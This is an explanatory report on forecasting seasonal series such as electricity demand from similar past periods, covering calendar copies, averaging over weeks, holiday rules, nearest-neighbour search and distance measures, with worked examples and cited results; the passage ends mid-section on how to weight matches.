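# Forecasting seasonal series from similar past days, weeks and years

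## What forecasting from similar past periods means

To forecast from similar past periods, a forecaster finds earlier stretches of a time series (a sequence of values at regular intervals) that resemble the present one, and reuses what came after them to predict what comes next. The method needs no equation for how the series behaves, but it does require a rule for deciding which stretches are similar and a record long enough to contain good matches.

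Suppose that late on a Tuesday, an electricity company wants to forecast demand for each hour of Wednesday. Demand rises and falls with the time of day, the day of the week and the time of year. Dudek (2015), in *Pattern Similarity-based Methods for Short-term Load Forecasting*, found all three cycles in three years of hourly demand in the Polish power system. Within any part of the year, the daily curves for Tuesday through Friday usually had similar shapes, while those for Monday, Saturday and Sunday looked different.

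The company can choose which period to reuse by its date. Last Wednesday is the obvious choice, since it is the same weekday and at nearly the same time of year. The Wednesday 52 weeks ago is another candidate. Tuesday's curve would work fairly well in Poland, but Friday's curve would give a poor forecast of Saturday.

Alternatively, the company can compare Tuesday's 24 values with those of every earlier day on record, keep the few closest days and average the days that followed them. The closest day might be last Tuesday or a Thursday two winters ago with similar weather.

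Forecasters often use both the calendar and a numerical comparison to choose similar past periods. Svensson (2016), in *Seasonal river flow forecasts for the United Kingdom using persistence and historical analogues*, compared a river's latest six or nine months of flow only with the same months of earlier years. This left one candidate per year, and Svensson then picked the best of them by numerical comparison.

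### The similarity assumption

Copying and searching both assume that if two stretches of a series are similar, what follows them is similar too. Dudek states this assumption most clearly for seasonal data. He cuts the record into days and turns each day into a pattern, a rescaled curve without the trend or the weekly and annual swings. He assumes that if the latest day's pattern, *xa*, is similar to an earlier day's pattern, *xb*, then the patterns that come a fixed interval after them, *ya* and *yb*, are also similar. The record contains *xa*, *xb* and *yb*, so the forecaster can estimate *ya* from *yb*, or more often from an average over several earlier days, and then convert the result back into gigawatts.

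Calendar copying relies on the same assumption without measuring how similar the periods are. It treats two Wednesdays a week apart as similar because they fall at the same point in the weekly cycle, and the forecaster learns only afterwards whether they were.

For some systems, there is a mathematical reason to expect similar states to have similar futures. The textbook *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (Tan, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem on the continuity of solutions for systems governed by a smooth differential equation. Under this theorem, states that start close together evolve continuously and stay close for a while, but the guarantee covers only a small neighbourhood and a limited time. Nobody has an equation of this kind for a country's electricity use, so in that case the assumption is an empirical claim about people's routines and the weather, which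 the forecaster has to check against past data.

Forecasting from similar past periods can fail even when the match looks excellent. *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles* (Platzer and Chapron, 2025) traces the errors of such forecasts to two causes. First, the best match is never exact, and in a chaotic system small differences grow. Second, the record is incomplete. Two Tuesdays may have identical demand curves, but if one is the eve of a public holiday, the Wednesdays will differ in a way that can't be predicted from the demand figures alone.

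Platzer and Chapron separated two causes of forecast error in a simulated system of three variables, using random noise to represent the unobserved detail. They varied only the starting point in some forecasts and only the noise in others. The starting point scattered the forecasts more in some states of the system, and the noise did in others. Finding closer matches in a longer record therefore removes only part of the error.

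Even when the assumption holds, it may not improve a forecast much. Svensson compared her analogue forecasts of river flow with persistence, a simple method that carries the latest month's departure from the seasonal norm forward unchanged. Persistence generally did better across 93 stations, especially where large underground stores make a river slow to respond, because the last month's flow there already contains most of the information about the next month's. Analogues made a useful contribution in the northwest of the country.

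Forecasting by analogy also has another meaning, which has little to do with the one used here. A firm launching a product with no sales history may borrow the sales curve of an existing product that seems comparable, and a political analyst may use a past crisis in the same way. In both examples, a person judges whether separate products or events are alike. The methods in this report instead calculate the similarity between stretches of numbers, normally from a single record. Dudek's definition also allows borrowing from other series that have changed in similar ways, but this similarity is calculated too.

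### Origins

Platzer and Chapron credit the word "analogue" to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whose 1969 study used pairs of similar weather states to estimate how far ahead the atmosphere is predictable. If two states from different years are nearly alike, one can treat either as the other plus a small error and watch the error grow. According to a later thesis, *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, Lorenz took five years of data, 1963 to 1967, at three pressure levels, and compared states from different years whose calendar dates were within a month of each other, which gave more than 400,000 pairs. He found no truly good analogue among them. Even the closest pair differed by more than half the average difference. The smallest errors grew by nearly ten per cent a day, doubling in seven or eight days. The whole atmosphere can vary in too many ways for five years of data to contain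 a near-repeat. For any series, how long the record must be to contain a good match remains a practical question.

The method entered hydrology as a statistical technique. In *Nearest-neighbor methods for nonparametric rainfall-runoff forecasting*, Karlsson and Yakowitz (1987) applied it to about 3,000 pairs of rainfall and runoff values from the Coshocton watershed. They tested it on a held-back part of the record against an autoregressive model and a unit hydrograph, the standard description of how a river responds to a burst of rain. They also argued from theory that, as the record grows without limit, the nearest-neighbour forecast approaches the best possible forecast under many conditions, including ones where the best forecast is not a linear function of the data. Most rival methods of the time were linear. However, the theoretical result does not show that 3,000 pairs are enough.

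In the same year, physicists studying chaos arrived at much the same procedure. Farmer and Sidorowich (1987), in *Predicting Chaotic Time Series*, described each moment by its current value and several earlier ones, called delay coordinates, and predicted the next step from the behaviour of nearby points only, a method called local approximation. They tried it on a standard chaotic equation and two laboratory flows, one of them a fluid heated from below, and claimed only short-term predictions. By 1990 ecologists were applying short-range prediction to records of measles, chickenpox and marine plankton to help distinguish chaos from measurement error. Chaos makes forecasts less accurate the further ahead they reach, whereas measurement error alone reduces the accuracy of near and distant forecasts about equally.

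Because the method developed separately in several fields, its terms differ. Meteorologists call similar past periods analogues, statisticians call them nearest neighbours, and power engineers call them similar days or patterns. Here, a *match* means an earlier stretch of the series that resembles the present, together with the values that followed it.

### Terms for seasonal series

The *seasonal period*, L, is the number of time steps after which a pattern repeats. According to *Complex seasonality*, a chapter of a widely used online textbook from OTexts, hourly data usually have three such periods: daily, weekly and yearly. The daily period is 24 and the weekly period is 7 × 24 = 168. A year averages 52.179 weeks, or 8,766 hours, so counting back 8,766 hours from noon on a Wednesday lands at 6 a.m. on a Tuesday. Counting back 52 whole weeks, or 8,736 hours, lands at noon on a Wednesday,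 and for electricity demand, matching the hour and weekday is usually worth being a little over a day out of step with the season.

A *lag* is the distance in time steps between a value and an earlier value that serves to predict it. In hourly data lag 24 means the same hour yesterday, lag 168 the same hour last week and lag 8,736 the same hour and weekday 52 weeks ago. *Autocorrelation* measures how closely a series follows its own past at a given lag. With y(t) for the value at time t, m for the mean of the series and d for the lag:

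r(d) = sum of (y(t) − m) × (y(t − d) − m), divided by the sum of (y(t) − m)²

A result near 1 means that high values tend to come d steps after high values, and a result near 0 means no linear relation. As the textbook chapter *Autocorrelation* explains, a seasonal series has larger autocorrelations at multiples of its seasonal period than at other lags. A trend also raises the autocorrelation at all short lags, because it makes values that are close in time close in size. In a steeply rising hourly series, a high autocorrelation at lag 24 is therefore weak evidence of a daily cycle unless the autocorrelation at, say, lag 12 is clearly lower.

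The *level* is the value around which the series currently varies, such as last week's average demand, and the *trend* is the slow rise or fall of the level. In the Polish data, the level shifted with the seasons and sometimes from one week to the next, and over several years it followed the economy. An old day can therefore have the same shape as the day being forecast but a different level.

The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps ahead to forecast, 24 in the example. The *matching window* is the latest w values, which the forecaster compares with earlier stretches, and k is the number of matches used in each forecast. The *seasonal naive forecast* repeats the last fully observed seasonal period. It is the simplest form of calendar copying and the usual baseline for judging other methods.

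### Measuring the error

Dudek cites a conservative estimate that cutting forecast error by 1% saves a 10-gigawatt utility up to 1.6 million dollars a year. But which of two methods is more accurate can depend on how one measures the error.

In this example, demand over three hours was 16, 20 and 20 gigawatts, and the forecast was 18, 19 and 21. The error is e = y − f, where y is the actual value and f is the forecast, so the errors are −2, 1 and −1. The training record is the part of the data that the forecaster may use to build the method. Over that record, repeating the value from one seasonal period earlier missed by an average of 1.6 gigawatts.

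| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | mean of abs(e) | 1.33 GW |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | mean of e² | 2.0 GW² |
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | 100 × mean of (abs(e) / abs(y)) | 7.5% |
| Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) | 200 × mean of (abs(e) / (y + f)) | 7.3% |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | MAE / mean of abs(y(t) − y(t − L)) over the training record | 1.33 / 1.6 = 0.83 |

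Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the single 2-gigawatt error makes up half of the MAE total but two thirds of the MSE total. A method that is usually close but occasionally far off will look better on MAE than on MSE.

MAPE is easy to explain to a manager, but it divides by the actual value, so it breaks down when that value is at or near zero, as a solar panel's output is every night. It also systematically favours low forecasts, according to Yohou's *Forecast Accuracy*, the documentation of a forecasting program. If a quantity cannot be negative, a forecast that is too low can be at most 100% wrong, while one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage. The symmetric version was meant to fix MAPE, but according to the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, it still divides by numbers close to zero and can even be negative.

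Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE instead and called it the best available measure. It has no units, so one can average it over series of very different sizes. The 0.83 in the example means an error 17% smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's average error on the training record. If the test weeks are unusually calm, a method can score below 1 and still be less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast on those weeks.

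### The rival methods

*ARIMA* (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts a value as a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. The textbook chapter *Autoregressive models* writes the autoregressive part as y(t) = c + φ₁y(t − 1) + … + φₚy(t − p) + e(t), where the φ's are weights estimated from the data and e(t) is random noise. "Integrated" refers to differencing, which removes a trend by modelling the change from one value to the next, or from one season to the next. The seasonal form, described in Penn State's *Seasonal Models*, adds values and errors at multiples of the seasonal period, which are lags 24, 48 and so on for a daily cycle in hourly data. ARIMA therefore uses the same past hours as calendar copying, but with fitted weights that stay the same for every forecast, whereas a search for similar periods may draw on a different part of the record each day.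 Dudek notes that ARIMA can easily include outside variables such as temperature, but can represent only linear relationships.

*Exponential smoothing*, or ETS, keeps running estimates of the level, the trend and the seasonal pattern and revises them with each new observation. In the simplest case, the new level is α times the latest value plus (1 − α) times the old level. With α at 0.3, the latest value has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21 and the one before that 0.147. The weights shrink at a fixed rate however relevant the old data are, so a similar cold week two years ago has almost no influence. The method is harder to use with hourly data, because a daily and a weekly cycle together need 168 starting values by Dudek's count. Later variants need fewer because similar weekdays share one daily cycle.

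A *neural forecaster* is a network of simple computing units with adjustable weights. Its input is the *lookback*, S, a fixed number of recent values, and its output is the next H values. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error over many such pairs from the record. The types range from multilayer perceptrons, the simplest, to convolutional and recurrent networks and newer designs such as NHITS. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Forecasting* (2025) announced a new Python edition of a standard textbook that covers all of these. Such a network can represent nonlinear relationships. After training, it forecasts using only the lookback and the weights, which encode what it learned from earlier years, whereas a matching method stores those years and looks them up when forecasting.

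A *pretrained forecasting model*, also called a time-series foundation model, is a neural network that its developers have trained on a large and varied collection of series. Most are transformers, the type of network behind language models. The user supplies recent values of a new series and gets a forecast with no further training, which the software guide *Forecasting with GenAI* calls zero-shot forecasting. Many of these models produce long forecasts in stages, feeding each prediction back in as input until they reach the end of the forecast period. A Manning book chapter lists good results from few local data points as a benefit, and a search for similar past periods has the least to work with when data are scarce. The same chapter notes that these models have higher computing costs and that a model built for one particular series may still do better.

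## Copying the same hour, weekday or date from earlier cycles

The seasonal naive forecast takes the last L observed values and repeats them in order until the forecast period is full. If t is the time of the latest observation and h is the number of steps ahead, then:

forecast of y(t + h) = y(t − L + 1 + ((h − 1) mod L))

The position t − L + 1 is the start of the last full cycle. "Mod" means the remainder after division, so as h increases, (h − 1) mod L counts up from 0 to L − 1 and then starts again. In hourly data with L = 24, the forecast for one hour ahead is y(t − 23), the same hour yesterday. For 24 hours ahead the remainder is 23, which gives y(t), the latest value. For 25 hours ahead the remainder is 0 again, so the forecast returns to y(t − 23), and a week's forecast repeats the same 24 values seven times.

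The textbook chapter *Some simple forecasting methods* uses the formula y(t + h − L(k + 1)) for the same forecast, where k is the integer part of (h − 1)/L. The common shorthand y(t + h − L) is correct only up to one cycle ahead. Beyond that, it refers to values that have not happened yet, as Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*. They call the forecast the period tile. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* lists "seasonal no-change" and "seasonal random walk" as further names.

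Forecasters often have to predict tomorrow before today's data are complete. MISO, which runs the power grid for about 42 million people in the United States, judges its forecasts for each day by the version produced at 2 p.m. the day before. At that hour, the last complete day is two days before the one being forecast. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (Triebe, Passow and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a copy from 48 hours earlier as its baseline. The baseline's MAPE averaged 9.46% over MISO's 37 utilities. Some of that error probably comes from mismatched weekdays, because a 48-hour copy uses Thursday and Friday to forecast the weekend, and the weekend to forecast Monday and Tuesday.

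### The weekday rule

A weekly copy always gets the weekday right, but its data are a week old. People who forecast electricity prices a day ahead have long used a rule that takes the newer data when it is safe to do so:

- For Monday, Saturday and Sunday, copy the same hour of the same day last week.
- For Tuesday to Friday, copy the same hour yesterday.

The target day and the day before it are both working days only when the target day falls from Tuesday to Friday. In a country with a Friday and Saturday weekend, the range would be Monday to Thursday.

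*Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures* (Ziel and Weron, 2018) traces the rule to a 2002 paper by Nogales and colleagues. Ziel and Weron tested it on 12 series of hourly prices, 11 of them from European markets with about four years of test data each. They report that always copying yesterday and always copying last week both did worse than the rule, but they did not publish the figures. They also repeat an earlier warning in the literature that carelessly calibrated models fail to beat the rule surprisingly often. *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series* (2025) still uses it as a benchmark.

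Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, nevertheless recommend the plain weekly copy for scaling the errors of other models. It is easier to compute, and the models rank the same whichever copy's errors are used as the divisor. The recommendation concerns only scaling, so it doesn't conflict with Ziel and Weron's finding that the weekday rule forecasts better.

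Copying the previous day makes less sense further ahead, because that day may not have happened yet. On a Sunday night, a forecaster predicting Thursday has no data for Wednesday and has to use Sunday, the last observed day, instead. *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (ChandraMohan, 2026) extends the rule to a week ahead in this way. A forecast made at the end of Sunday would then use Sunday's curve for Tuesday to Friday, so copying the same weekdays from the previous week would be the better choice.

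### Averaging several cycles

A forecaster can average the same hour over several weeks instead of copying one week. Haben, Giasemidis and colleagues (2018) compared the options in *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand*, using 100 feeders (local cables that each supply a few dozen homes) in Bracknell, England. They forecast hourly demand up to four days ahead for 53 days in October and November 2015.

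| Forecast | MAPE |
|---|---|
| Same hour yesterday | 20.26% |
| Same hour last week | 18.67% |
| Same hour 52 weeks ago | 23.44% |
| Mean of the same hour in the last 4 weeks | 15.72% |
| Mean of the same hour in the last 5 weeks | 15.73% |
| Best model tested (autoregression with weekly and annual profiles) | 14.64% |

The result for copying yesterday's value may look better than it should, because the published formula uses the value from 24 hours before the target even when the target is several days away. Averaging over four weeks closes almost three quarters of the gap between copying last week's value and using the best model.

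A short derivation shows where the gain comes from. Suppose that demand at a given hour of the week is a fixed seasonal value c plus noise, and that the noise has mean zero and variance s² and is independent from week to week. Last week's value was c + e₁ and next week's will be c + e₀. The weekly copy then has the error

(c + e₀) − (c + e₁) = e₀ − e₁

Because the two noise terms are independent, the expected squared error is s² + s² = 2s². Half of it comes from next week's noise, which nobody can predict, and half from last week's noise, which the forecaster copied along with the seasonal pattern.

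Averaging m weeks replaces e₁ with the mean of m independent noise terms, and that mean has variance s²/m. The expected squared error becomes

s² + s²/m = s²(1 + 1/m)

If values for the same hour and weekday vary independently around a constant mean with variance s², the expected squared error of a forecast that averages them is 2s² with one past week, 1.5s² with two, 1.25s² with four and 1.2s² with five. Using four weeks instead of one removes three quarters of the error above s², which is the only part averaging can reduce, and further weeks help little.

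The Bracknell results fall somewhat short of this. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, the average absolute error is proportional to the square root of the average squared error, so averaging four weeks instead of copying one should multiply it by √(1.25/2), or 0.79. That would reduce the error from 18.67% to about 14.8%, but it only fell to 15.72%. Adding a fifth week should have cut the error by another 2%, but it made no difference. One likely reason is that demand was changing during the test, since evenings in England get darker and colder through October and November.

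When the season drifts, old weeks do harm. Suppose c rises by g every week. The values in an m-week average are (m + 1)/2 weeks old on average, so the forecast is too low by g(m + 1)/2, and the expected squared error is

s²(1 + 1/m) + g²(m + 1)²/4

With noise of s = 10 megawatts and a drift of g = 4 megawatts a week, this gives:

| Weeks averaged (m) | Noise part | Drift part | Expected squared error |
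|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 16 | 216 |
| 2 | 150 | 36 | 186 |
| 3 | 133 | 64 | 197 |
| 4 | 125 | 100 | 225 |
| 8 | 113 | 324 | 437 |

Two weeks are best here, and four are worse than one. With half the drift, three weeks would be best. Haben and colleagues also chose the number of weeks separately for each feeder, using the last month of the training data, and got 15.80%, slightly worse than using four weeks for all of them.

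The derivation also assumes independent noise, but real noise often persists, as when a cold spell raises demand for days. *Local Short Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (2017) reports that a four-week average left highly autocorrelated errors, so a forecast that was too low in one hour was usually too low in the next. A forecaster who sees that the average was too low all morning can therefore improve on it by raising the afternoon's forecast.

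### Weighting daily, weekly and yearly copies

Yesterday, last week and last year carry different information, so equal weights are not always best. The simplest alternative is to set the weights by judgement. *Hybrid Modelling Approaches for Forecasting Energy Spot Prices in EPEC market* (2020) modifies the weekday rule in this way. Its forecast for Friday is the average of Thursday's price and last Friday's, because people start the weekend on Friday afternoon. Its forecast for Monday is the average of the prices on the previous Friday and the previous Monday. Saturday and Sunday copy the same day last week, and Tuesday to Thursday copy the day before.

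The forecaster can also let past data choose. ChandraMohan did this for eight hourly series of electricity demand, each tested in up to four parts of a year. The candidates were the daily copy, the weekly copy, the weekday rule and a blend:

forecast = α × daily copy + (1 − α) × weekly copy

He tried α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, kept the candidate with the lowest mean absolute error over 42 days, and applied it unchanged to a later 42 days. For forecasts one day ahead, the chosen candidate beat the plain weekly copy in 24 of 30 cases, tied in four and lost in two. For forecasts a week ahead, it won in 21 cases, tied in four and lost in five.

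In one zone of Tetouan, Morocco, the choice cut the week-ahead error from 921.0 to 607.4. In another zone in the same quarter, it raised the error from 814.0 to 865.8. Forty-two days contain only six Mondays, so a candidate can be selected by luck. The large number of wins still makes the selection worthwhile on these series, although several of the series come from the same city or collection of meters and probably behave alike.

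Regression goes further and estimates a separate weight for each lag. Ziel and Weron fitted one equation for each hour of the day. Its core is

forecast for day d = b₀ + b₁ × y(d − 1) + b₂ × y(d − 2) + b₃ × y(d − 7) + a term for the weekday

where every y is the price at the same hour. The full version adds yesterday's lowest, highest and last prices. They re-estimated the weights every day on the latest 730 days, after a transformation that reduces price spikes. Copying yesterday is the special case in which b₁ is 1 and everything else is 0. A regression can also do something that no copy can. If yesterday's price was freakishly high, a b₁ below 1 passes on only part of the excess, and the constant and weekday terms pull the forecast back towards a normal price for that day. *A data-driven merit order* (2025) sets the weekday rule beside a larger regression that includes the same hour on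 each of the last 14 days, the season, expected demand and fuel prices.

Leaving out the seasonal lag can make such a regression forecast badly. Martínez and Frías (2026), in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, advise including lag 12 for monthly data and lag 7 for daily data with a weekly cycle. Their example is a quarterly series that runs 5, 5, 5, 10 every year. A model that uses only the previous quarter's value cannot forecast this series, because a 5 is followed by another 5 twice a year and by a 10 once. The value from four quarters earlier always equals the one being forecast. When all four quarters have clearly different levels, the previous quarter's value is enough, since it identifies which quarter comes next.

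The lags also have to be long enough for their values to be known when the forecast is made. *A flexible forecasting model for production systems* (2021) describes defaults for forecasting hourly data 24 hours ahead. The inputs include the mean of the same hour over the last three weeks and the means of lags 24 to 191 and lags 192 to 359. No lag is shorter than the horizon, so the model never uses its own forecasts as inputs. The last two means each cover one full week, and comparing them shows whether the level has been rising or falling.

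A yearly copy usually needs an adjustment for level before it joins the others. Suppose that a utility wants to forecast demand at 18:00 next Tuesday. Demand at 18:00 last Tuesday was 500 megawatts, and on the matching Tuesday 52 weeks before the target it was 470. Mean demand over the last seven days is 450, against 420 in the corresponding seven days a year earlier. The scaled yearly copy is

470 × 450/420 = 503.6

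Averaging the scaled value of 503.6 with the weekly copy of 500 gives 501.8. Weighting the weekly copy at 70% gives 501.1, so the weights hardly matter here. The scaling matters much more, because averaging the weekly copy with the unscaled 470 would give 485. Seven-day means suit the scaling because each includes every weekday once, though a public holiday in either week would distort the ratio. The method also assumes that demand at 18:00 grew by the same percentage as overall demand.

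### Keeping the calendar aligned

A lag of 52 weeks, or 364 days, suits electricity demand because it keeps the weekday, but it is off by a day or two from the same calendar date. A series such as solar output depends on the date but not the weekday, so its lag is 365 days, or 366 if a 29 February falls in between.

The small mismatch grows over several years. Six steps of 52 weeks miss the original date by seven or eight days, so a forecaster who averages many years should make one of the steps 53 weeks. A leap day has no matching date in the previous year, but a 364-day lag still pairs it with the same weekday, such as Tuesday 29 February 2028 with Tuesday 2 March 2027.

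When the clocks change, counting back a fixed number of hours can lead to the wrong time of day. In most of Europe, the last Sunday in March has 23 hours and the last Sunday in October has 25. Counting back 168 hours from 8 a.m. on the Monday after the spring change leads to 7 a.m. on the previous Monday, when fewer people are up. Looking up the weekday and clock time is safer than counting hours. Ziel and Weron gave every day 24 values by interpolating the missing hour in March and averaging the doubled hour in October.

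Copying from a year earlier can also go wrong around the clock change, because the date of the change varies. Arora and Taylor (2014), in *Short-term Forecasting of Anomalous Load Using Rule-based Triple Seasonal Methods*, normally go back 52 weeks in British demand data, but in some years they go back 53 for a few weeks around the change. This can help in a year like 2008, when Tuesday 25 March came before the clock change. The day 52 weeks earlier was 27 March 2007, two days after the clocks had gone forward. Going back 53 weeks gives 20 March 2007, when the clocks were still on winter time.

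### Holidays

A public holiday causes errors in calendar copies both on the day and afterwards. Demand is much lower on a holiday Monday than on an ordinary one, so last week's ordinary Monday is a poor guide. The daily copy then repeats the holiday's low demand on Tuesday, and the weekly copy repeats it the following Monday. The forecaster can easily avoid these later errors by skipping the holiday and copying the latest ordinary day of the same kind. To forecast the holiday itself, the forecaster has to choose an earlier holiday to copy.

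Arora and Taylor compared four rules for this choice in Britain:

| Rule | Earlier day to use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same holiday last year | Good Friday, 21 March 2008: use 6 April 2007, 350 days earlier |
| 2 | The same holiday when it last fell on the same weekday | New Year's Day 2008, a Tuesday: use 2002 |
| 3 | The same holiday when it last fell on the same side of the divide between weekdays and weekends | Boxing Day 2009, a Saturday: use 2004, a Sunday |
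| 4 | The same holiday when it last fell on a day with a similar demand curve, treating Tuesday to Thursday as alike | Christmas Day 2007, a Tuesday: use 2003, a Thursday |

For Easter, Rules 3 and 4 also require the holiday being forecast and its reference holiday to fall on the same side of the spring clock change. Good Friday 2008 came before the change, so its reference is Good Friday 2005, which also came before it.

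The study used half-hourly demand from 2001 to 2009, estimating its models on the first eight years and forecasting the ninth, up to a day ahead. The test year had 18 special days. Each model used demand from the chosen holiday instead of the usual value from 52 weeks earlier. Rule 3 did best overall. It roughly halved the MAPE on special days for exponential smoothing, seasonal ARMA (ARIMA without the differencing) and a third method that compresses the weekly pattern, compared with the same models without a holiday rule.

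Rule 2 did poorly even though it matches the weekday exactly. Its reference days can be many years old, and demand may have changed since then. Arora and Taylor also treated all the days around Christmas as interchangeable only for this rule. That may have made its forecasts worse too, so the test does not isolate the effect of age.

France has more kinds of special day. In *Rule-based Autoregressive Moving Average Models for Forecasting Load on Special Days*, Arora and Taylor (2018) adapted Rule 3 for 24 French special days in 2009, again after estimating on the previous eight years. They sorted the days into seven categories, which separate holidays from the days beside them. A Friday after a Thursday holiday, for example, has lower demand than a normal Friday because many people take it off. For Friday 22 May 2009, the day after Ascension Day, the reference is Friday 18 May 2007, the day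 after Ascension Day two years earlier. Sometimes there is no good reference. Bastille Day fell on a Tuesday in 2009, and the data held no earlier Monday between a weekend and that holiday, so they used the Friday after Bastille Day in 2005.

They tested both copying the values from the earlier holidays as the forecast and using them as inputs to a model. The table gives the MAPE on special days for the shortest and longest horizons.

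| Forecast | 1–3 hours ahead | 22–24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the most recent Sunday | 11.66% | 11.71% |
| Copy of the same holiday last year | 10.49% | 10.65% |
| Copy of the same holiday on the same weekday | 11.72% | 11.84% |
| Copy of the same holiday, matching weekday or weekend | 10.09% | 10.25% |
| Copy of the same holiday on a day with a similar curve | 10.98% | 11.15% |
| Seasonal ARMA without a holiday rule | 1.13% | 7.29% |
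| Seasonal ARMA with the holiday rule | 0.53% | 3.22% |

As in the British result, copies are most accurate when matched on weekday or weekend, and requiring the exact weekday makes them less accurate. But even the best copy is far less accurate than a model that ignores holidays. A few hours into a holiday, the model's inputs already include that day's low demand, which lowers its forecasts for the hours ahead. A copy uses no data from the current day, so its errors hardly change with the horizon.

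Using the same earlier holidays in the seasonal ARMA model cut its day-ahead error by more than half. The gain depended on the model. With the same French rule, the error 22 to 24 hours ahead was still 6.90% for exponential smoothing and 6.69% for a neural network.

The plain copies were also at a disadvantage because Arora and Taylor did not scale the old megawatt values to current demand, which is easy to do. In the example above, scaling alone raised the yearly copy from 470 to 503.6, a change of 7%, so a scaled copy of last year's holiday might have done considerably better than 10%.

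## Searching the record for stretches that resemble the latest data

If the past three days have been unusually cold, a copy of last week may be a poor forecast even though its weekdays are right. The standard way to search the record for a better match is the *k-nearest-neighbour* method, or kNN:

1. Take the latest w values as the matching window.
2. List every earlier stretch of w values that has H known values after it. These stretches are the candidates.
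3. Calculate the distance between the matching window and each candidate.
4. Keep the k candidates with the smallest distances.
5. For each step ahead, average the values that followed those k candidates.

A record of n values contains n − w − H + 1 candidates, where w is the length of the window and H is the horizon. *Time Series Forecasting with KNN in R*, by Martínez, Frías and colleagues, describes software for the method and gives an example with 132 months of data. With a 12-month window and a one-month horizon, that record contains 120 candidates. The paper also forecasts the temperature in Nottingham for January 1931, using the 12 months of 1930 as the window and k = 2. January temperatures of 34.8 and 40.0 °F followed the two closest matches, so the forecast was 37.4 °F. Both matches ran from January to December. The method didn't require this, but year-long windows that start in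 different months look very different.

A shorter window can easily match the wrong part of the cycle. Suppose that it is Friday night and a bank wants to forecast Saturday's withdrawals from a cash machine, in hundreds of pounds. The matching window is the last three days, and the record offers three candidates:

| Stretch | Days | Values | Next day | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | Wednesday to Friday | 52, 50, 64 | ? | |
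| A | Wednesday to Friday | 50, 49, 63 | 90 | 2.4 |
| B | Wednesday to Friday | 55, 52, 70 | 98 | 7.0 |
| C | Monday to Wednesday | 51, 52, 62 | 55 | 3.0 |

The distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared differences. For A it is

√((52 − 50)² + (50 − 49)² + (64 − 63)²) = √6 = 2.4

With k = 2, the closest candidates are A and C, and the forecast is (90 + 55)/2 = 72.5. But C's next day was a Thursday, so 72.5 lies between a normal Thursday and a normal Saturday and would be a poor forecast for either day. If the bank considers only stretches that run from Wednesday to Friday, it keeps A and B instead and forecasts (90 + 98)/2 = 94.

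### Measuring the distance

Euclidean distance squares each difference, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones. Manhattan distance adds the absolute differences, which gives 4 for A, 11 for B and 5 for C. The choice seems to matter little for electricity demand. Dudek, in *Similarity-based Approaches to Short-term Load Forecasting*, compared pairs of days in the Polish power system from 2002 to 2006, after rescaling each day. He measured how well the distance between two days predicted the distance between the days that followed them. The correlation was 0.67 with Euclidean distance and 0.65 with Manhattan distance.

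Both measures place two stretches far apart when their levels differ, even if their shapes are the same. Correlation ignores the level and compares only how the values rise and fall. In the cash machine example, the matching window has a correlation of 0.9997 with B, 0.998 with A and 0.977 with C. A search by correlation would therefore keep A and B and forecast 94 without any information about the weekday. That result is partly luck, since three values can easily correlate highly by chance. The bank would also need to adjust B's 98 for B's higher level.

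To turn a correlation r into a distance, Martins, Lagarto and colleagues (2022), in *Short-term load forecasting using time series clustering*, use

d = √((1 − r)/2)

which is 0 for identical shapes and 1 for exactly opposite ones. This is closely related to Euclidean distance. If the forecaster first subtracts each stretch's mean and scales the result to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between two stretches is 2(1 − r). The two measures then put the candidates in exactly the same order.

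*Dynamic time warping* allows for differences in timing. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) gives the example of the series 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. The second is the first moved one step later, yet they differ in four places, so their Euclidean distance is √4 = 2. Warping can pair a value in one series with an earlier or later value in the other. The calculation fills a table with one row for each value of the first series and one column for each value of the second. Each cell holds the squared difference between its two values plus the smallest total among the neighbouring cells above, to the left, and diagonally above and to the left. The last cell holds the smallest total of any allowed pairing.

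In this example, the total falls from 4 to 2, and the distance from 2 to 1.4. The distance doesn't reach zero because warping must pair the two stretches' first values with each other, and likewise their last values. The forecaster can also limit how far apart in time paired values may be by using only a band around the table's diagonal, as *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020) explains.

Much of the evidence for warping comes from classification, where the task is to name the type of a series. Bagnall and Lines (2014) ran tests on 77 such problems in *An Experimental Evaluation of Nearest Neighbour Time Series Classification*. Standard classifiers beat a nearest-neighbour search fairly easily when it used Euclidean distance, but not when it used warping with a well-chosen limit.

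These results may not apply to seasonal forecasting. A classifier can label a shape correctly even if it occurs an hour late, but a forecast of the evening peak has to get the hour right. With daily data, warping could also match a Friday with a Saturday. Warping is also slow, because comparing one week of hourly data with another means filling 168 × 168 = 28,224 cells instead of calculating 168 differences. It makes more sense after the forecaster has removed the seasonal pattern. In *Déjà vu*, Kang, Spiliotis and colleagues (2019) do this, then smooth and rescale each series and search a collection of other series for matches, using warping as one of their distance measures.

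### Weighting the matches

The simplest forecast gives all k matches equal weight. The alternatives give closer matches more weight, according to either their rank or their distance.

Tajmouati, Wahbi and colleagues (2021), in *Applying k-nearest neighbors to time series forecasting*, use rank. The match in position j receives the weight

(1/k) × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/k)

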